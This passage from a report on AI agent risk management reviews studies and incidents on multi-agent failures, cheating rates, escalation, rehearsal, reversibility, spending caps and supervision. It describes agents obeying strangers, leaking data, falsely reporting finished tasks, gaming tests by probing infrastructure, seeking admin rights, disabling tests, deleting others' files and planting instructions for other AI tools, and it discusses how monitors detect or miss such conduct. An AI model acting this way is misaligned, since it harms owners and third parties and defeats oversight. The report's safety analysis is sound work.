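OpenAI's limits also failed technically, since agents crossed a boundary that software was supposed to enforce. This case is therefore weaker evidence about open environments than the AISI one. AISI's agents had permission to use the internet and never broke out of their virtual machines, yet they still reached people nobody had meant to involve.

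### Agents with different owners

OpenAI and AISI each controlled all the agents in their tests and could stop any of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call this singular governance, the first of three tiers. In the second, several organizations run agents under agreed rules, as on a trading platform. In the third, open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure and nobody has authority over all of them. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can then arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organization's controls. Most of the available numbers come from the first tier, where the problem is easiest to control.

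*Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied AI agents that people other than their owners could reach. The agents ran in a live laboratory and had lasting memory, email accounts, a chat service, files and a shell. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes normally and sometimes as attackers. In the eleven cases the paper describes, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on the computers they used. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise, similar to the misleading report Lemkin received from Replit.

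The participants were looking for failures, and eleven selected cases cannot show how common any failure is. But the cases are good evidence of what kinds of harm can occur. An owner who gives an agent an email account and a shell can now foresee that a stranger may get it to run a command, even without knowing who will ask or what the command will be.

There is even less evidence from fully open settings. In the AISI exercise, an agent planted instructions for other people's AI coding tools to read and follow. It also sent strangers files containing code for them or their tools to run. AISI reports no resulting harm. Agents also meet on Moltbook, a social network made for them, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes such communities among the risks it evaluates.

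Researchers have studied the second tier mainly by simulation. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an artificial market in which agents shopping for customers and agents selling for businesses search, ask questions, negotiate and pay. With good search results, the strongest models made purchases close to the best available. But all the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. A business owner could not have deduced this from the seller agent's permissions, because it depends on how other people's buying agents choose.

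Small early differences can also decide how a market turns out. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) names feedback, competition and path dependence (later results depend on the order of earlier ones) as reasons such markets soon become too complicated to solve on paper.

Suppose two equally good agents each start with one customer, and each new customer picks an agent with a probability equal to its share of customers so far. If the first newcomer picks agent A, agent A's share rises to two thirds, and so does its chance of attracting the next one. After 1,000 newcomers, every possible split is equally likely, so agent A is as likely to have attracted 3 of them as 500 or 997. Someone who knew everything about both agents could predict that their shares would settle down, but not at what values.

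Simulating the market thousands of times shows how often each result would occur, assuming that real customers choose as the simulated ones do. But the real market runs only once, and the owner of agent A cannot tell from these rates which result it will produce.

So far, these studies show that agents pass on information, habits and instructions, and that a buyer's quirks can matter more than a seller's quality. None of them shows a chain of reactions among agents as large or as fast as the flash crash of 2010.

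### How often agents cheat

Testers have better numbers for a milder form of the same behaviour, which they call cheating or reward hacking. An agent cheats when it gets a good result in a way the testers had not intended or had prohibited. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

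Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Faisal, the 25 scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

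The differences between models are large enough to matter to anyone choosing one, but an average over 25 scenarios does not show how the cheating is distributed across them. A model with a rate of 8.0 per cent might cheat in 8 per cent of runs in every scenario, or it might cheat every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, the useful forecast is 100 per cent for an owner whose work resembles those two scenarios and close to zero for most other owners.

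More repeats would not help much with this, because they measure each scenario more precisely but add no new situations. Suppose Gray Swan had drawn its 25 scenarios at random from everything people ask agents to do, and a model had never cheated in any of them. By the 3/*n* rule, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 12 per cent of situations lead the model to cheat. But researchers wrote the scenarios, which is a sensible way to find cheating but does not produce a random sample of open use.

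The measured rate of cheating also depends a great deal on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports 1,518 runs of 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. Without any instruction against cheating, 37.1 per cent of the passes involved it. Earlier audits found much lower rates. One reported cheating in 3.4 per cent of successful runs, and the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3 per cent of its logs from the Cybench benchmark.

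Part of the gap between the two results comes from their different denominators, as it did with the Patriot's friendly fire. In the new study, models passed an average of 41.5 per cent of tasks but only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so about 15 per cent of all runs were passes by cheating. That is about 50 times NIST's figure. Using 37.1 per cent, the share of passes that involved cheating, would make the difference more than 120 times. Different models, tools and detection methods may all have contributed to the remaining fiftyfold difference. NIST says that its figures show what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model.

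Kouremetis also tested whether stricter instructions would help. When the instructions listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the measured tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and an instruction against cheating made four models cheat more. The remaining cheating involved fewer web searches for answers and more probing of the test's infrastructure. An owner who adds a prohibition may therefore get less cheating, but of a kind that the earlier measurements did not cover.

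MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, cites a much higher rate in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. Most published rates are probably too low. In July 2026, AISI used a language model to look for cheating in the records of its own evaluations. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

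There is still an argument for applying such rates more widely. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such a model may cause more serious trouble where more is at stake. Gray Swan's results give this some support. The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that the differences in rates come partly from how companies train their models, not just from the choice of scenarios.

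This is a reason to trust the order of the models more than the percentages, though even the order may change between kinds of task. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's ordinary tasks, but a slightly older version, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulated security exercises more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two results need not conflict, since the versions differ. Still, testing only ordinary office work would have given little warning of what happened in the security exercises.

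A low rate can also go with many incidents if people use the agent enough. At 0.8 per cent, an owner who assigns 500 independent tasks a week should expect about four cases of cheating, and a week without any would be unusual, with a probability of

0.992<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.02

Whether four cases matter depends on what the agent did in each. The tracker would count a run as cheating whether the agent skipped a test, deleted another team's file or deceived a stranger. The Decoder reports that AISI, discussing its own results, warned that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed constant, because more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm.

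### Routine work and missing reports

Lists of incidents overrepresent failures because people rarely report tasks that agents complete correctly. Reid and colleagues describe organizations that already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write production software. Most of this work presumably goes well enough, or the organizations would stop using agents. AISI also stresses that the overwhelming majority of its 122 runs went as intended, that the public cannot buy the models in the configurations it tested, and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

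METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a highly selective list of 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, where it found more than 100 successful solutions that involved cheating. It listed only those it considered most interesting. Another 24 cases come from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Treating the 44 cases as typical of agent work, or even of agent cheating, would exaggerate how bad it usually is.

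Twenty-five of the cases combine overreach with deception, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if it had been in place.

But the reported incidents can also understate the problem. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not notice. AISI discovered its own incident through a general alarm about network traffic, three days after the activity began. OpenAI's staff erased a message board without knowing it existed. AISI and OpenAI both employ specialists in AI safety, and most businesses that use agents have far fewer people looking for such incidents.

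Reporting habits also distort comparisons between companies. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public documents, 21 come from reports that Anthropic published about its own models, and three from OpenAI. Anthropic's agents may misbehave more often, or Anthropic may publish more detail. A customer who chose the supplier with the fewest reported incidents might be choosing the one that discloses least.

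Reporting bias therefore rules out calculating a rate from the incidents. Whether forty-four cases is a high rate depends on whether agents did a thousand tasks or a billion, and agent use has no agreed measure comparable to the miles Waymo's cars have driven. Reid and colleagues note that researchers often don't agree on how to measure the failure rate of even a single agent. Reporting bias is a much weaker objection to conclusions about the kinds of harm agents can cause. One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can invent people to deceive a maintainer.

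METR's catalogue covers only agents that deliberately went against what their users intended, so it also leaves out unintentional harm, which may be more common than deception. It would not include the jar-buying agent's three-year offer, for example. The company might not notice the cost of that offer until the price of jars fell.

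## Ways to make an agent's effects easier to foresee

Nobody can yet reliably tell an owner how often an agent will cause harm in ordinary work. The owner can still reduce how much needs to be predicted, or limit the damage from a wrong prediction. In 2026, governments began to publish advice on how to do this.

### What governments advise

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator IMDA, sets out what a company should do before it starts an agent. IMDA revised the framework in May after comments from more than 60 companies. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, called the January version the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents.

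The company should first ask whether it needs an agent, since a program with fixed steps may do the job. It should then estimate how bad an error could be and how likely one is. An error does more damage if the agent can change sensitive data or take actions that are hard to reverse. Errors are more likely if the agent chooses its own steps or reads material from outsiders. The company should give the agent only the tools and data it needs, write a fixed procedure where the task allows one, and prepare a way to take the agent offline. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. It expects some risk to remain whatever the company does, and the company has to decide whether to accept that risk.

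On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced stricter advice, written with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until testing and standards mature, it advises them to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

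Neither document measures how much harm its advice prevents. The Singapore framework includes many case studies, but most describe a company's own system and few report failures.

### Fixed services and known counterparties

If an agent deals only with listed services, and those services accept only certain requests, the owner can examine each of them beforehand. Reid and colleagues call one version of this "lock down the operating scope". A locked-down agent has few tools, follows a written procedure, answers from approved documents and passes on its results in a format that software can check. Testers attack it from outside by playing a hostile customer, and from inside by taking the place of the language model and trying to get past the limits. Reid and colleagues think this approach suits jobs such as handling insurance claims or refund disputes. The alternative is to let a general-purpose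 agent rely on shared systems for checking identity and reputation, but these are largely immature.

Locking down an agent mainly restricts what it can do and does less to limit what it encounters. Anyone can still write to a refund agent, including other people's agents, and Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown counterparty as potentially hostile. But if the agent can only refund the purchase price, refuse, or pass the case to a person, its owner knows the possible decisions however strange the request is.

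To close an agent's environment, the owner also has to control who and what can reach the agent. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in one of the Singapore case studies, gives its internal agents as much company information as possible. But it gave an agent built to talk to outsiders a separate, selected set of data, and employees checked outsiders' messages before the agent received them. The drug company MSD by default confines agents that come with a supplier's software to that supplier's own system, because their behaviour across several systems may not have been exhaustively tested.

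The evidence that such measures work is indirect. In tests by Google and Singapore government agencies, a malicious chatbot told a browser-using agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and the agent sometimes complied. A list of approved sites would have blocked those visits. But nobody seems to have measured how much harm the same agent does in closed and open environments.

A list of services also goes out of date. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute on public servers that offer tools to agents, which found that the share of servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. An owner who approves such a tool may be approving software that no person has read closely and that its maker can change after it is approved.

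Known counterparties can also surprise the owner. The food company's harmful contract came from an ordinary negotiation with the one supplier its agent could write to. An order form would have prevented that contract. But an agent limited to the form could not look for a cheaper supplier or propose terms that weren't on it, which may be why the company wanted an agent.

### Agents that stop or ask for help

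An owner can also leave the environment unrestricted and rely on the agent to detect when conditions become unfamiliar, as a driverless taxi does when heavy rain begins. The agent then has to stop or ask for guidance, but recent tests suggest that it may fail to do so even when the problem is obvious.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took 102 programming repairs that agents could complete and interfered with the environment in twelve ways, such as making the source files read-only. For each run they marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to identify the obstacle, which came after about 7.5 steps on average, out of a permitted 80. Where only outside help could solve the problem, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6 per cent of runs, but in about a third of runs they continued until they ran out of steps. One agent tried to gain administrator rights,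 read protected credentials and disabled the test it was supposed to pass.

Chen and colleagues gave the agents a tool for handing the task to a person and told them when to use it. This cut the share of runs that used up all their steps from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent, and the share with an unsafe request after the evidence was available from 3.89 to 0.68 per cent. One model hardly ever used the tool.

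A read-only folder produces an error message, but many gaps in an agent's knowledge don't, and agents handle these gaps much worse. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured information in 300 programming and database tasks. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the gaps. The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

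| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The scoring is strict, because each task had three to five gaps and an agent had to resolve all of them. Claude resolved 61 per cent of the gaps in database tasks. An agent with that chance of resolving each gap independently would resolve every gap in a four-gap task only about 14 per cent of the time. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Trinh and colleagues found that training helps, since a fairly small model learned to ask better questions and solved more tasks.

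In the same paper, Claude found 61 per cent of the gaps when it could look at the database, but 11 per cent when it had only the task description. Most of the gaps emerged only during the work, so an owner learns little by asking an agent at the start whether it has everything it needs.

Even an agent that notices its uncertainty has to decide how much is too much. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat this as a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error, so the agent should ask when that exceeds the cost of asking, which means when

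*p* < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75 per cent sure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions of real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. They estimated how accurate each model's predictions had to be for the model to act on its own at least half the time. This threshold ranged from 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini to more than 91 per cent for several others, and model size did not predict it. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its own accuracy.

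They then trained one model to work through the formula. It chose correctly almost every time when the prompt included the likely accuracy of its predictions. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84 per cent. In an open environment, nobody can supply the figure, because it would have to come from similar earlier cases.

The rule also becomes impractical when an error could be very expensive. Suppose a question costs $10 of a manager's time and a bad contract costs $50,000. The agent should then act alone only if it is at least 99.98 per cent sure. By the 3/*n* rule, that much confidence requires about 15,000 similar cases without an error. An agent that applied the formula without overstating its confidence would ask about nearly every contract.

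The jar agent might not have asked, since nothing in the exchange indicated a problem. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance covers this case better than the tests do. It recommends that agents stop and escalate when uncertain, but also that designers or operators decide which actions need approval, so that seeking approval does not depend on the agent noticing a problem.

Stopping may not be safe either. Unlike a taxi stopped at the kerb, an agent that stops halfway through a negotiation may leave an offer open. Hsu and colleagues say that when an agent asks for help because it is uncertain, the handoff "is where the risk resides". Whoever takes over needs to know what the agent has already done, but in 35.7 per cent of the handoff reports that Chen and colleagues reviewed, the agent had only partly described its progress and what it had checked.

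### Rehearsing the task

An owner can also run the task in a simulation first. If the food company had its agent negotiate a thousand times with simulated suppliers, some suppliers would probably ask for a longer contract. The manager would see that the agent sometimes agrees, and could limit the contract's length before the real negotiation.

Tuan and Sanyal tested how well such rehearsals can cover the rules that an agent has to follow. They covered financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. For each of these five settings they listed 25 legal requirements, 125 in all. A language model then wrote test scenarios in four different ways:

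- from only the agent's role and the name of the industry
- by combining invented types of user with categories of situation, a common commercial method
- from passages of text about the industry's rules
- from a structured database of roles, rules and measures of performance

Each of the four methods was run three times in each of five settings and produced 30 scenarios per run, for a total of 1,800. The database method covered the most legal requirements, at 48.3 per cent, but still left more than half untested. The method based on types of user covered 33.1 per cent, and the difference between these two methods remained when two other language models wrote the scenarios. The other two methods covered about 41 and 45 per cent, and the database method's smaller leads over them could be due to chance.

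Tuan and Sanyal also planted 25 faults in the agents' instructions, such as a wrong threshold for classifying bad loans. Running the agents through the scenarios exposed between 40 and 57 per cent of the faults, depending on the method. The method with the best legal coverage exposed the fewest, although this was not true for the other two language models. No agent in the study reached the 95 per cent pass rate that Tuan and Sanyal propose for approval.

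The comparison between methods calls for caution because Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates, the same author wrote both the database and the checklist of requirements, and a language model judged the results. But these conflicts would tend to favor the database method, so they give little reason to doubt its modest scores. The people who planted the faults also knew what they were, and faults that nobody has thought of are probably harder to catch.

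Rehearsal finds real problems. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, running alongside the normal process without deciding anything. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulation showed that the cause was a setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Under Vietnamese law, the bank would have been liable for those misses.

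That fault was inside the bank's own system, but a rehearsal is less informative about other people. Reid and colleagues suggest that an owner who does not know the counterparties should build plausible ones, perhaps from copies of the owner's own agent, but they warn that the results depend heavily on how the owner imagines the counterparties. Organisations that know one another can test their agents together, which is more realistic. Testing with real outsiders would be more realistic still, but it can harm them, as the AI Security Institute found when its agents had open internet access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being tested.

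### Actions that someone can undo

Foresight matters less if mistakes are easy to repair. IMDA therefore treats reversibility as one of the main measures of an agent's risk. If an agent books a meeting on the wrong day, it can move the meeting, but it cannot take back an email it has sent to a customer.

Dayos, a software company in Singapore, designed its system around this idea when it replaced its IT help desk with an agent. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. About 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Dayos says the change saved $121,000 a year in licence fees,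 but it gives no error rate.

The lowest tier also includes access requests, and a reviewer checks a sample of the agent's decisions only every two weeks. Dayos argues that errors in this tier cause no lasting damage because every action is reversible. But if the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, the reviewer can withdraw it ten days later, and that person may already have read and copied the files.

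Disclosure is the clearest example of an effect that nobody can reverse. Another is a third party's reliance on what the agent did. When an agent places an order, the seller may ship goods, set aside stock or hire subcontractors, and cancelling the order undoes none of this. Reid and colleagues call both problems "cross-boundary irreversibility", because the owner has no power to correct a mistake's effects inside another organisation. Rollback, which could restore the database that Replit's agent deleted, works only on systems the owner controls.

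An owner can sometimes delay the point at which an agent's action becomes irreversible. Reid and colleagues propose clearance periods, during which managers on either side can stop a deal between agents before it takes effect. With a one-day clearance period, the food company's manager could have withdrawn from the three-year contract after the supplier accepted. But the supplier would have to agree to such a period, and both companies would lose some of the speed they use agents for.

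No clearance period helps once a secret has left the company, so the owner has to keep the secret from the agent. Reid and colleagues describe a method in which the agent works only with placeholders, such as a label instead of a customer's date of birth. Separate software inserts the real value if the recipient is authorised to have it. This works for data in fixed fields, but it is much harder to apply to a negotiating position, which the agent has to know in order to negotiate.

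### Limits on the worst case

All the approaches so far require some prediction, even if only of which actions can be undone. A worst-case bound requires less prediction because it limits the possible harm whatever the agent does. An agent with a $100 prepaid card can lose at most $100, even if nobody can predict what it will buy.

The payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, works under a bound of this kind. Before each monthly run, the company caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the cap and blocks any that would exceed it. If salaries came to $500,000 and the margin were $25,000, for example, no error or malicious instruction could make the agent pay out more than $525,000.

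The ceiling stops the total from exceeding base salaries by more than $25,000, but it would not by itself stop the agent from sending the whole $525,000 to the wrong people. Terminal 3 addresses that risk separately by never giving the agent bank account numbers.

A cap also works only if software checks it every time the agent acts. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 when it meant $10,000, then corrects the figure during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it makes a deal above the new limit. The company's only practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

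Caps on single agents also add up. If 200 agents may each spend $1,000 a day, the worst case is $200,000 a day, which could happen if they all share a fault. Hsu and colleagues want limits on the whole platform as well as on single agents, partly because of shared faults. A claim that no session can exceed those limits is stricter than an error rate, because a single counterexample would disprove it. If testers found one, every agent that relied on the limits would lose its assurance.

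The main weakness of a worst-case bound is that it covers only the quantity it measures. A spending cap of $0 would not have stopped the jar agent's three-year offer. A cap on commitments would have stopped the offer, but not kept the agent from disclosing a recipe or insulting the supplier. A limit on the number of strikes a weapon can make is also a worst-case bound, and has a similar weakness.

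Some harms have no natural unit to cap, so the best an owner can do is make them impossible, by keeping the recipe out of the mailbox or blocking messages to anyone but the supplier. Permissions and expiring access help people predict an agent's effects only by ruling some of them out, and the agent then can't produce those effects even when the owner wants them.

### Supervision in place of foresight

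If someone watches an agent constantly and can stop it, perhaps nobody needs to predict what it will do. People supervise new employees this way without first listing every mistake they might make. A supervisor only has to recognise a command to delete a database when it appears, which is much easier than working out beforehand how the agent might come to issue it. This also works for sequences of steps that no tester would have tried.

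Tuan and Sanyal object that monitoring after deployment intervenes only once the harm has happened. This is too sweeping, because a monitor that holds a payment until someone has checked it acts before the harm. Whether supervision can prevent a harm depends on a comparison of times:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the agent < time until the harm is done

If an agent sends a message every two seconds and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to read an alert and press stop, 15 more messages will go out before the agent stops. In the AI Security Institute's exercise, nearly all the delay was the time it took to notice the problem. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents act for both buyer and seller, a deal may close before either company's staff can intervene.

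Software can react faster, as when the exchange's automatic pause in 2010 came within seconds. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the model that ignored the handoff tool did better with an external monitor, which detected signs of a blocked task and prompted the agent to review what it could still do. After the testers removed the obstacle, 21.8 per cent of the model's repairs succeeded with the monitor, compared with 7.6 per cent without it. But the monitor followed rules that the researchers had written for obstacles they already knew about. IMDA also suggests alerts for unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. These alerts also require someone to decide beforehand which quantity to watch and how large a deviation should trigger an alert.

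The owner can avoid the race by making the agent wait for approval before each action, but this can produce too many requests. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent work impractical at scale, because people who approve requests all day become tired and begin to trust the system too much. It recommends requiring approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions. Like Hsu and colleagues, it also recommends checking regularly that reviewers are not approving requests by reflex.

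Companies reduce the number of approval requests by letting one approval cover many actions. Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, may read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for a session, and permission to run a type of command can be permanent for a project. An engineer who grants permanent permission today also approves the command's use next month, when circumstances may have changed. The engineer is judging in advance, much as a commander does when activating a weapon. CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious, such as one that fetches the usual web page but also writes an unexpected file.

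Supervision is most useful when the owner has also delayed any harm the agent could do. A one-day clearance period gives a person time to read a contract that two agents agreed to in seconds, provided the agents don't produce more contracts in a day than that person can read.
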